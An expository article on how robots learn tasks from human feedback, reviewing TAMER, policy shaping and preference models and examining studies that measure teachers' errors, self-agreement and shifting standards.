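# Errors and Shifting Criteria in People's Feedback to Learning Robots

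## How robots learn from human judgements and what they assume about the teacher

A robot can learn a task from a person who watches it and reacts. The person approves or disapproves of a movement, suggests a different one, or picks the better of two attempts, and an algorithm uses these reactions to work out what the robot should do. Researchers took up this kind of teaching largely because the alternatives are hard, while judging a task is usually easier than doing it. Few people can write a formula for carrying a cup of coffee well, and people who demonstrate a task by steering a many-jointed robot arm often do it badly.

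People make mistakes in their judgements, and some change their minds about what they want while teaching. Any algorithm that learns from people therefore relies on a model of how teachers go wrong, even if its designers never write one down. The usual model treats each mistake as random and unrelated to the others, and assumes that the teacher's standard stays the same throughout.

### A robot with a cup of coffee

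In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which in this task means the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, and the positions of the laptop and the person. An action is one command to the arm, such as a small movement to the left. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when the robot follows a policy. The reward is a number that scores what the robot does, with higher numbers being better.

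Merker and colleagues build the reward for the coffee task from four features that the robot can measure: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where each φ is the total of one feature along the way and each w is how much the teacher cares about it. The robot can compute the φs for any trajectory. Only the teacher has the weights, and learning the task means estimating them.

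The teacher can help in three ways. With evaluative feedback, she judges what the robot just did, either as good or bad (binary) or on a scale (scalar). With action advice, she suggests what it should do next, such as "lift the cup higher here". With a preference comparison, she watches two trajectories and picks the better one. These methods require different amounts of knowledge. Advice carries the most information, but Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a person can often tell whether a robot did well or badly without knowing why, and then she has no advice to give. With comparisons, she doesn't have to choose a number. An algorithm can treat a suggested action roughly as a "good" label on an action the robot has not taken yet, so most of what holds for labels also holds for advice.

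### TAMER: predicting the teacher's approval

Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), starts from the supposition that the teacher carries around a function H(s, a): the amount of approval that action a earns from her in state s. The algorithm keeps an estimate of this function, Ĥ, and in its basic form always takes the action with the highest predicted approval:

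chosen action = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Whenever the teacher presses a key, the algorithm compares her signal h with the prediction and corrects the weights of its model:

error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

new weights = old weights + step size × error × features of (s, a)

Suppose the model predicts +0.2 for swinging the cup behind the laptop and the teacher presses a key worth −1. The error is −1.2. With a step size of 0.1 and a single feature of value 1, the prediction drops from 0.2 to 0.08, and after a few more such presses another route has the higher score. If the teacher presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because she may have stopped paying attention. TAMER does no planning. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's consequences when she judges it, so the algorithm can choose the action with the highest predicted immediate approval.

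People need time to react, so when actions follow one another quickly, feedback may arrive after the action it was meant for has passed. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill, actions came about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. In the slower game of Tetris, nine people trained programs that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The self-taught programs that Knox and Stone compared them with cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, though some did far better after hundreds or thousands of games.

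TAMER does not explicitly model how the teacher errs. But repeated small corrections pull Ĥ towards a kind of average of the feedback for similar situations, and an average is a good guide only if the mistakes fall in both directions and are unrelated to each other. TAMER therefore implicitly assumes independent noise. Knox and Stone suspected that the teacher's standard is not fixed and that H is "a moving target", since a teacher will probably expect more for the same praise as the robot improves, but they noted that they had not tested this. To handle such changes, they chose a learning method that updates a little at a time, so that later feedback can overwrite earlier feedback. The robot can then follow a teacher who changes her standard, after some delay, but the algorithm cannot tell a new standard from a run of careless key presses, because it receives both only as an error term.

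### Policy shaping: judgements as labels on actions

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposes treating "good" as a label, a claim that the action was the right one in that state, rather than as an amount of approval. It assumes that the teacher knows the right answer but that her feedback is occasionally garbled on its way to the robot, so each label is correct with probability C, the consistency parameter. At C = 1 every label is correct, at C = 0.5 the labels are no better than coin flips, and at C = 0 every label is wrong, which would be just as useful as every label being correct if the robot knew it.

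The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Say an action has received p "good" labels and n "bad" ones. If the action really is good, the probability of such a record is proportional to C^p (1−C)^n. If it is bad, the exponents change places. Start from even odds, write Δ for p − n, and the common factors cancel:

Pr(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, set C to 0.7 when they used the method with real people in 2015. With three more positive than negative judgements (Δ = 3), the probability is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370, or about 0.93. One positive label alone gives 0.70, and two give 0.84. To choose an action, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the one from the robot's own trial and error, then rescales the products to sum to one.

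Multiplying C by itself three times, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.93, is justified only if the teacher's mistakes are independent. If she misjudged the action once for a reason that is still there the next time, the second and third labels are copies of the first, and the probability should have stayed at 0.70. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a teacher who has misjudged a state-action pair once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

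The formula assumes a fixed standard because Δ is a running total that ignores when each label was given. Three "good" labels and no "bad" ones give 0.93, and so do fifty-three "good" labels and fifty "bad" ones. The second set clearly doesn't fit the model, since a teacher with C = 0.7 should produce about 72 labels of one kind out of 103. She may have approved of the move all morning and disapproved of it all afternoon, but the formula would still return 0.93.

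In the fuller version of their method, Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has exactly one best action, so praise for one action counts against all the others. When several moves in their test games were equally good, they slightly reduced the reward for all but one so that the assumption held. A robot can move a coffee cup round a laptop on a kitchen table in many acceptable ways, and a teacher who approved of two of them would look inconsistent under this version without having made a mistake.

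### Comparison learners: the Bradley-Terry model

For preference comparisons, most designers use a model that statisticians know as Bradley-Terry and roboticists often call Boltzmann-rational. The probability that the teacher prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

Here R is the reward that the teacher has in mind and β measures how reliably she acts on it. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better trajectory. Her chance of picking one trajectory over the other depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β = 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, and she picks each half the time when the rewards are equal. The teacher therefore errs mostly when the rewards are close, whereas in policy shaping C is the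 same for every action. This is more believable than a constant error rate, though people also give wrong answers to easy questions.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and trained a neural network to find the reward function under which the recorded answers were most probable. Early experiments led them to add a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because a rater's chance of error does not fall to zero as the difference between the clips grows. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never exceeds 95%, even when one clip is clearly better. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that flipping a simulated teacher's labels at a fixed rate corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike, and produces answers that no reward function can explain.

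The two assumptions are easy to find here, since Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, states one of them outright. He takes the teacher's answers to be conditionally independent, each resting only on the current question and the weights w, which lets him multiply them:

P(all answers | w) = P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer n | w)

This product uses one w for the whole session, which assumes that the teacher's preferences stay the same. Christiano and colleagues make the same assumption when they fit their reward function to a store of all comparisons so far, in which an answer from the first five minutes weighs as much as one from the fifth hour. Bıyık treats changing rewards as a separate case, in which preferences switch by a learnable rule according to what has just happened in the environment. That case differs from one in which the teacher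 reconsiders what she wants.

The model has spread well beyond comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, corrections and even plain praise fit the same form. Praise becomes a choice between what the robot did and what the teacher expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(β R(done)) / (exp(β R(done)) + exp(β R(expected)))

This model is also still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to several types of feedback at once. Merker and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of it, still multiply the probabilities of the answers together, but they give each feature its own β, because a person who is paying attention to the laptop may hardly notice how close the cup comes to someone's arm. Errors then concentrate on the neglected feature instead of spreading evenly across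 all features.

### Why designers keep the simple teacher

Researchers model people's errors as flips of a biased coin for practical reasons, though none of them seem to believe that people really err this way. Policy shaping has one number to set, which describes only the teacher, whereas the three rival methods that Griffith and colleagues tested had settings that needed retuning whenever the task grew. A richer model would also need more data. Estimating a separate error rate for each situation requires several judgements of each, and people lose patience after some hundreds of judgements. Christiano and colleagues gave their simulated robots 700 human answers per task.

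Averaging repeated judgements reduces the effect of mistakes. If each judgement is right 70% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine about 90%. Griffith and colleagues conclude that, for any accuracy C other than 0.5, enough feedback will lead the robot to the best action with certainty. A designer who accepts this can mostly ignore errors and collect more labels.

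There is some evidence that the crude model works better than its simplicity would suggest. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a Boltzmann teacher with a β fitted to the person can approximate many known systematic biases. It also finds that setting β too high, and so trusting the teacher too much, is particularly harmful. Griffith and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. When labels were actually 80% correct, setting C to 1.0 sped up learning in both their games, while setting it to 0.55 made the feedback nearly worthless. Neither study tests why the results differ, but the likely reason is that the game-playing program could also use the game's score to correct its errors, whereas a robot that learns the reward itself from the teacher has no other signal.

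The policy-shaping result is also limited because Griffith and colleagues tested their method on an oracle, a simulated teacher that gave correct labels at a set rate. The experiments therefore show only that the method handles the kind of error it assumes. The researchers wrote that a static C may not be enough for real people, and the studies of real teachers support this.

### Four things that look like noise

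Suppose the robot swings the cup behind the laptop and the teacher presses "good", although the designer classified this as a bad move. The teacher's response has at least four possible explanations.

She may have hit the wrong key or glanced away. This is a slip, and she would probably press "bad" if she saw the same movement again. The standard model describes only slips.

Or the teacher may be sitting where the laptop's screen hides the cup, so she never sees it tilt. She will press "good" every time the robot takes this route. Because this error is persistent, more labels do harm by making the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

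She may also see everything clearly and like the route because it keeps hot coffee away from her. In that case she disagrees with the designer but has made no mistake. In a driving simulation from Bıyık's user studies, one user preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another would accept some collisions, which he or she saw as near misses, for the sake of speed. In another task from these studies, a robot knocks an object into one of two baskets. Most people preferred the far basket, but three preferred the near one. Others who wanted the far basket rated a wild overshoot above a clean hit in the near one, because they saw the overshoot as at least an attempt at the far basket.

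Finally, her standard may have changed, which is called a criterion shift. Twenty minutes ago, she accepted any route without a spill. Now that the robot rarely spills, she has begun to expect a level cup, and she would no longer give this movement the "good" that is on record. Bıyık notes that when a user alternates between two sets of preferences, a method that looks for a single reward function treats the alternation as noise.

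Each case needs a different response. Collecting more labels corrects for slips. A teacher who makes a persistent error needs a better view, or a question that draws her attention to what she missed. A difference of opinion calls for no correction of the teacher, and after a criterion shift the robot should discount her older feedback. All four may appear in the data as the same "good" where the designer expected "bad", and an algorithm generally can't tell them apart without information beyond the labels. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with feedback such as clicks and likes rather than with robots, starts from the result that error rates which vary from item to item generally can't be recovered from noisy feedback alone, so it assumes a small set of labels known to be correct.

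### Three yardsticks for error

Researchers can count the errors of a person teaching a robot by comparing her judgements with one of three things: a reference policy they assume is correct, her own earlier judgement of the same behaviour, or other people's judgements. The four cases appear differently in each comparison.

| What happened | Against a reference policy | Against her earlier judgement | Against other people |
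|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | counts as an error | usually shows as disagreement | usually shows as disagreement |
| Persistent error | counts as an error | does not show | shows unless the others share it |
| Difference of opinion | counts as an error, wrongly | does not show, rightly | counts as an error if she is in the minority |
| Criterion shift | error rate changes partway through | shows as disagreement, like a slip | shows if the others keep the old standard |

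Of the three, only a reference policy can catch a mistake that everyone makes every time. But it can also count good feedback as an error if the policy covers only one way to do the task well. Cederborg and colleagues built an oracle from one way of always winning at Pac-Man, and it marked down moves that belonged to other ways of winning. A person who recognized those moves as good and approved them would be scored as making errors. The problem gets worse as tasks become more like housework, which can be done in many acceptable ways and has no final score.

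Comparing a teacher's feedback with other people's judgements requires no ideal policy, but it treats the majority view as correct. Bıyık's three users who liked the near basket would be rated as bad teachers. The majority can also be wrong. If people neglect certain features because nobody can attend to everything at once, as Merker and colleagues suppose, other people may well neglect the same ones.

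Comparing the teacher's judgement with her own earlier one avoids both problems and directly tests whether her mistakes are independent. If they are, and she correctly judges whether a clip is good or bad with probability C, then her self-agreement, the probability that she judges a repeated clip the same way twice, is C² + (1−C)². For C = 0.7 that is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%, so the kind of teacher Cederborg and colleagues assumed would contradict herself on about two clips in five. If a teacher differs from the reference policy on 30% of clips but agrees with herself on 90%, independent mistakes can account for an error rate of only about 5%. The rest must be persistent errors or differences of opinion. Self-agreement cannot distinguish between those two, and it will be too high if she remembers her first answers.

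## Scoring human teachers against an ideal policy: the Pac-Man and cup-catching studies

A policy that performs a task well can still be a poor standard for judging feedback on it. Cederborg and colleagues found this in 2015 when they had people and an oracle evaluate the same games of Pac-Man. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) scored people's feedback on a real robot arm against the choices of a trained program.

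### People and an oracle judge the same Pac-Man moves

Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets while a ghost wanders the corridors. In Cederborg and colleagues' version, eating a pellet earned 10 points and clearing the board earned 500. Running into the ghost subtracted 500 points and ended the game, and each step subtracted one point. Griffith and colleagues had tested policy shaping only with simulated teachers, and Cederborg and colleagues wanted to know whether it worked with people. They expected people's feedback to be useful but not as good as an oracle's.

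The experimenters recorded themselves playing on two boards, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. After playing the game for five minutes and practising on another video, 26 volunteers watched the recordings. Pac-Man paused briefly after every move so that the volunteers could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. Their feedback did not change what happened on the screen, so everyone judged the same moves, and any difference in the results had to come from the feedback.

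Cederborg and colleagues built the oracle using Q-learning, in which a program learns from the game's score through trial and error. They ran it until they had a policy that always won. The oracle marked a recorded move as good if this policy would have made the same move and as bad otherwise. It gave no feedback on moves the program had never tried during learning.

The researchers then trained new Q-learning programs, using policy shaping to steer their choice of moves with one set of feedback at a time. They fixed C at 0.7 throughout. They compared average scores over the first 1,000 games rather than final scores, because a program eventually learns these boards even without a teacher.

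| Source of the feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would count as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's feedback raised the average by 18 points on each board, while people's feedback under open-ended instructions raised it by 36 and 59. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 780 training runs as separate observations although the runs come from only 26 people. But even if all the spread in the scores came from differences between people, the margin of error would be about 6 points on one board and 23 on the other, compared with the people's leads over the oracle of 18 and 41 points.

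A bigger limitation is that Cederborg and colleagues built their oracle from a single winning policy. Repeating the training 100 times averages out random variation in the learning program's results, but it can't show whether a different winning policy would have made a better teacher.

### Why the oracle's feedback was worse

Cederborg and colleagues examined the oracle's labels and found that it had rejected winning moves in a number of states. For example, if there are pellets on both sides and the ghost is far away, it may hardly matter which side Pac-Man clears first, but the policy has to pick one, and the oracle rejects the other. The oracle did better when the choice mattered more. It approved the move when only one would escape the ghost, and it never approved a move into the ghost.

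With C at 0.7, three such labels lower the estimated probability that a winning move is good to about 0.07. The oracle gives the same wrong label every time the move comes up in the same state, which makes it an extreme example of the teacher in Cederborg and colleagues' footnote, who may repeat a misjudgement.

The study does not show how often the volunteers repeated their own mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues never calculated the volunteers' error rate, and the value of 0.7 was an assumption about a "significantly flawed, but still useful" teacher. They conclude that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable. The experiment shows that policy shaping works with human feedback, at least when the learner also has the game's score to go by. It does not test whether the volunteers' mistakes were independent, and a learner can do well even if it wrongly assumes they were.

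The results for different instructions suggest that the oracle's strictness was part of its problem. After the open-ended round, the volunteers judged the same videos again, mirrored left to right to look unfamiliar. Half were told that silence would count as approval, and that they should press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure the move was the best one. Their feedback produced scores of 447 and 371, almost exactly the oracle's. The other half were told to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes, and their scores stayed close to those from the open-ended round.

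Cederborg and colleagues attribute this to what people were told about silence. But the instructions also changed the standard for judging moves, and the volunteers who had to accept only the best move taught about as well as an oracle that rejected every move except its own. Because both things changed at once, the experiment can't separate the two explanations or cleanly measure how often people agreed with themselves, even though each person judged every move twice.

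### Correct feedback and useful feedback

Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), a group that includes most of the original team, point out in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* that the Pac-Man experiment was not designed to show why people did better. People may have approved of several ways to win. They may also have steered the learner towards one that happens to be easy to learn.

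To find out how much approving several solutions helps, Sahni and colleagues built simulated teachers that differed only in which solutions they approved. In one of their grid worlds, two equally short routes lead to a goal, and one runs alongside pits that end the attempt with a penalty. One teacher approved of both routes, while others approved of only one. When the learner always started from the same place, it learned more slowly from the teacher that approved of both. Its average reward became statistically indistinguishable from the best possible at about episode 177, compared with episode 109 for a teacher that approved only of the dangerous route. The narrower feedback spared the learner from exploring half the grid. When the learner started from random places in a larger version of this world, the teacher that approved of every optimal move was among the best, because the learner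 then needed to know what to do everywhere.

Pac-Man is probably closer to the version with random starts, since the ghost turns randomly at junctions and keeps putting the learner in new situations. So the original explanation remains plausible. But the grid worlds also show that feedback can be wrong about a move and still help the learner, so nobody can work out the volunteers' error rate from the Pac-Man scores. The separate finding that the oracle gave negative feedback on winning moves holds whatever caused the difference in scores.

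Scoring feedback against every optimal policy would not completely solve the problem either. In *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues found that 60% of participants preferred to discourage the learner from exploring the risky part of a grid world, although the route through it was also optimal. These teachers had a sensible reason to disapprove, since a beginner is likely to fall into a pit, but a scoring method that accepts all optimal moves would count their disapproval as an error.

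### What happens to an error rate when the yardstick is too narrow

The effect of a narrow reference policy on a measured error rate is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of the teacher's judgements that really are wrong, and let a be the share of the robot's moves that are good but differ from what the reference policy would do. On those moves the yardstick has everything backwards, so that it counts her correct judgements as errors and her errors as correct. If she errs equally often on all moves,

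measured error = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a

Suppose one move in five is a good alternative, so a = 0.2. A flawless teacher then gets an error rate of 20%, and a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time gets 26%. A researcher who observes 26% can't recover the 10% without knowing a. To estimate a, the researcher would need to know which of the other moves were good, and the reference policy doesn't include that information. If more than half the moves are good alternatives, a careful teacher scores worse than a careless one. With a = 0.6, the flawless teacher's error rate is 60%, while a teacher who is wrong 30% of the time gets 54%.

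These spurious errors also recur whenever the same move comes up, so they look like persistent errors in the data. A study that measures only agreement with one policy therefore can't show that people make persistent mistakes, even if it repeatedly finds the same disagreement in the same situations.

The same problem arises with scores on a scale. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people watch a robot play Set, a game in which players look for three cards that match or differ in the right ways. The robot made a fixed series of wrong selections on each board before it found the solution, and people scored every selection from 1 to 10. A wrong selection can be close because it contains some of the cards from the solution or because its cards satisfy some of the rules. A separate regression for each person showed that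 nine gave weight only to the solution cards, seven only to the rules, and 20 to both.

The two criteria explained 84% of the variation in a typical participant's scores, so these people were not erratic. Nearly everyone gave correct selections full marks, but they disagreed about the failures, where there was more than one reasonable way to give partial credit. If a researcher had judged them against the solution cards, the seven people who cared only about the rules would have looked like poor teachers, although they consistently applied a standard that also fits the goal of the game. The choice of standard did affect how useful the scores were, since some strategies trained a learning program significantly better than others.

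### How researchers simulate teachers

Despite these problems, many researchers test their algorithms on oracles because they can't recruit new volunteers for every version of a program. Huang and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. They found 13 in the 2020 to 2022 proceedings of three leading robotics conferences and added five foundational papers, including those on TAMER and policy shaping. Three of the 18 papers used feedback only from simulated teachers, five used feedback only from people, and ten used both.

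In every case the researchers derived the oracle from known facts about the task or from a fully trained policy, and most used a single oracle that always responded immediately and correctly. In 11 of the 18 papers, they acknowledged that human feedback differs from an oracle's, for instance because people make mistakes, respond late or accept imperfect behaviour. But only one paper in the review included a second, imperfect oracle, which gave wrong feedback 32.7% of the time.

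That figure comes from Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid containing a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. The workers had to mark every action as a nice move or a bad one. Of their 14,505 signals, 4,739 (32.7%) were wrong, and Wang and colleagues gave their simulated non-expert the same error rate. This is better than most such choices because it is based on data from people.

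But the researchers again set the standard for correctness. Wang and colleagues describe tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation whose formulas specify what the robot must eventually do, always do, or do until something else happens. In the study for which they report the error rate, participants broke complicated missions into simpler tasks and described each one in English, and the researchers later translated the descriptions into formulas. They counted a signal as correct if it matched the best policy for the formula, and they call the other signals errors only "given our LTL translations of the tasks". The 32.7% error rate therefore includes slips and real misjudgements, along with any cases in which the translation missed what the participant meant.

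In a task from their other user study, the instruction was to start at the fridge and stay there. The formula required the robot to be at the fridge at all times, so a robot that started anywhere else had broken the rule no matter what it did next. Participants were unsure what feedback to give in this case, and some praised the robot for approaching the fridge. This praise makes sense from someone who wants the robot at the fridge, but it conflicted with the formula and made the learning algorithm fail.

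Despite the measured error rate, over 60% of participants taught each of the five complicated missions to a high standard. Wang and colleagues credit their training procedure, which drops a candidate task only when others fit the feedback better. They may well be right, but teaching would also succeed more often than the error rate suggests if some of the signals counted as errors were not mistakes. The measured rate of 32.7% is close to the 30% that Cederborg and colleagues had assumed, but this is probably a coincidence, because they chose their value without measuring anything and the later figure depends on a particular set of tasks and translations. The 32.7% is also only an average, so it does not show whether the errors came at random or were concentrated in a few confusing situations.

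### Measuring accuracy, strictness and bias in the cup study

Huang and colleagues wanted more realistic oracles, so they measured how people's feedback differs from a perfect oracle's. In their task, a robot arm holds a plastic cup and has to put it down over a small, stationary, ball-shaped robot. The arm can move forward, backward, left or right, or lower the cup. The researchers recruited 24 people on campus, nearly all with little or no experience of robots, and analysed the feedback of 22. Each person watched ten attempts and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones.

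The "perfect" oracle used as the reference came from a policy trained by Q-learning, which caught the small robot in only 90% of 30 consecutive attempts. The oracle also counted only one action as best in each position. If the target is ahead and to the left, the arm can reach it in the same number of steps by moving forward first or left first, so a person who approves of both moves would disagree with the oracle about one of them.

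The researchers describe each teacher by five attributes. Two concern timing: frequency is the share of actions that get any feedback, and delay is the time between the start of an action and the response. The other three are accuracy, strictness and bias, which they calculate from the net feedback on each action: +1 if most of the button presses were positive, −1 if most were negative, and 0 if there were none or they cancelled out. With N as the total number of actions,

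accuracy = number of actions with correct feedback / N

Feedback is correct if it is +1 for the oracle's best action or −1 for any other action. Silence is neither, so every action without feedback lowers the accuracy. A teacher who responds to 70% of the actions and is always right scores 0.7, and so does a teacher who responds to every action and is wrong 30% of the time. In policy shaping, however, the first teacher has C = 1 and the second has C = 0.7. Huang and colleagues say that their formula counts missing feedback as a failure, but in the next sentence they describe accuracy as agreement with the oracle "for each provided feedback", which would exclude silence.

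Counting silence as a mistake confuses how often people respond with how well they judge, and people are often silent. About half the participants in the cup study did not respond to every action, and the volunteers in the Pac-Man study were silent 30% of the time. Silence may also be a form of feedback. Cederborg and colleagues found that their learner did better if it treated silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told that silence would mean disapproval. They note that this may only reflect the quality of the recorded games, since labelling every recorded move "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad".

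For strictness, Huang and colleagues rank the five possible actions in each position from the worst (r = 0) to the best (r = 1), with steps of 0.25 in between. Then

strictness = ½ × (average r of approved actions + average (1 − r) of disapproved actions)

Huang and colleagues intend a score close to 1 to mean that the teacher approves only of the best actions, but the formula as printed doesn't measure this well. If the robot performs actions of all five ranks equally often, a teacher who approves only of the best action scores ½ × (1 + 0.625), or about 0.81. A teacher who approves of everything except the worst action gets the same score, ½ × (0.625 + 1). Someone who presses buttons at random scores about 0.5. The score mostly measures how well a teacher's approval follows the ranking, whatever her threshold for approving. Most participants scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which Huang and colleagues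 take as evidence that people are more lenient than an oracle. People may be more lenient, but erratic feedback, or feedback given for other reasons, would produce similar scores.

Bias compares how often the teacher approves with how often the robot did what the oracle would have done:

bias = ½ + ½ × (share of actions approved − share of actions that were the oracle's choice)

A bias of 0.5 is neutral, and 90% of participants were slightly above it. People may well be generous to robots, and Huang and colleagues suggest kindness as one reason for the higher scores. They also suggest that people recognize several ways to solve a task, which alone would be enough to raise the bias above 0.5. If 20% of the robot's actions are good alternatives to the oracle's choice, a flawless teacher who approves of them has a bias of 0.6.

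The study provides little evidence on accuracy, because Huang and colleagues plot each participant's value but give no average or range in the text. They report that people fell short of the oracle and that accuracy, frequency and delay varied more from person to person than strictness and bias did. They suggest that people were less accurate probably because they had their own criteria and objectives, which would make much of the shortfall a difference of opinion. In a separate simulation, a learner improved more slowly when the oracle's accuracy dropped, and eventually failed to learn if the oracle accepted worse and worse actions. This is compatible with the Pac-Man result, because approving of an inferior action is different from approving of an equally good one.

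### What people believed about their own feedback

After giving feedback, the participants in the cup study used sliders to make an oracle behave as they thought they had. Eight of the 22 set its accuracy to 0.99 or higher. Self-reported accuracy had a weak positive correlation with measured accuracy, which was not statistically significant and could be due to chance (ρ = 0.332, p = 0.131). A ρ of 1 would mean that both measures rank people in the same order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

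A sample of 22 is too small to show that people have no idea how accurate they are. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.65. The two measures also differ in how they count silence. Someone who responded only when she was sure could reasonably believe that nearly all her feedback was right, yet her accuracy under the formula would be low.

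The high self-ratings may also reflect the sliders' starting positions, which matched the perfect oracle. A participant who left the accuracy slider alone would be counted among those claiming near-perfect accuracy. Seven people reported a delay of at most a hundredth of a second, which is impossible for a human, so at least some of the settings probably reflect the starting position. People judged their bias much better (ρ = 0.634, p = 0.002), although they did not find it especially easy to adjust. Strictness showed no sign of a relationship (ρ = −0.011), but that may be a measurement problem, given how the formula works.

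None of the formulas can deal with a criterion shift like the one participant P6 recalled. P6 said that at first they tolerated failed attempts to catch the target and let the robot explore, but once it was better at catching, they gave more negative feedback "to push it to catch faster". A single accuracy value would average over these two standards and treat the early patience as a series of mistakes. One interview can't show how common such shifts are, and studies designed to look for standards that change with performance offer better evidence.

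Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers differences between people but not changes within one person. Each participant judged ten attempts drawn from only five recorded trajectories, so people must have judged some of the same movements twice under the same instructions. Comparing these repeated judgements could have revealed something about changes within a person, but the researchers did not report how often the judgements agreed.

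## Ninety people who judged the same robot clips twice

Researchers can test how stable a person's judgements are by showing her the same behaviour twice without telling her. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) built the study in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* around such repeats. Many designers avoided scores on a scale because they thought people gave them too inconsistently, and Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether binary feedback was steadier.

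### One hundred clips and their repeats

A humanoid robot had to move its arm to a green button and press it. With each action it moved the arm about four or five centimetres left, right, forward or backward, or lowered it. Yu and colleagues chose an easy task so that confusion about the goal would not make the feedback erratic. They filmed the robot following a partly trained policy, which succeeded in three attempts and failed in three, and cut the film into 100 three-second clips of one action each.

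They then recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of them marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone watched a short video of a person pressing the button and then judged 200 clips. The second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, but nobody told the participants this. In a pilot, three robotics researchers failed to notice the repetition, which suggests that memory did not inflate the results much. However, Yu and colleagues don't report asking the 90 participants whether they noticed it.

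Because the clips were recordings, the robot could not improve or react to the feedback, and its behaviour was the same in both sessions. Any change in a person's judgements between sessions therefore cannot be due to a change in the robot's behaviour.

### How often people agreed with themselves

On average, people who gave binary feedback repeated their first label on 76.3% of the clips. For scalar feedback, the rate of agreement depends on how close two scores have to be to count as the same. The last two columns of the table show the agreement expected from someone who picks answers at random, either from the whole range or only from the scores 6 to 10.

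| What counts as agreement | Measured self-agreement | Random answers, whole range | Random answers, 6 to 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: same label | 76.3% | 50% | – |
| Scalar: same score | 25.2% | 9% | 20% |
| Scalar: within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 52% |
| Scalar: within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 76% |

Binary feedback was significantly more consistent than scalar feedback when scores had to match exactly or within one point, but not when they could differ by two points (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as self-consistent as binary feedback if small mismatches are allowed.

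This comparison favours scalar feedback. With a tolerance of two points, up to five of the eleven possible scores count as agreeing with the first. If a teacher gives a movement a 4 and later a 6, the study counts this as agreement, although an algorithm that splits scores at five would treat the first as criticism and the second as praise. A teacher with only two buttons who wavered just as slightly could easily contradict herself. The tolerance also makes agreement very easy for people who use only part of the scale. Someone who picked scores at random from 6 to 10 would agree with themselves 76% of the time, almost the measured average.

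Yu and colleagues report that most participants used the scale more evenly than that. For a person who uses the whole scale, the two-point rule is harder to satisfy by chance than the binary one. Settling the matter would require correcting each person's agreement for how often they would agree with themselves by chance, and Yu and colleagues don't report this. Still, people's two scores for the same clip were usually within two points of each other, which may be good enough for an algorithm that needs only a rough measure of how good a movement was.

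### From self-agreement to an error rate

The formula for self-agreement under independent noise also works in reverse, so it can turn the binary figure into an error rate. If ε is the probability that a teacher reports the opposite of her fixed opinion of a clip,

self-agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If A is the measured self-agreement, solving for the smaller value of ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

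With A = 0.763, √(2A − 1) is about 0.725 and ε is about 0.14. A teacher who flips about one answer in seven would produce the observed average. In policy shaping, this corresponds to C = 0.86 if her underlying opinions are all correct.

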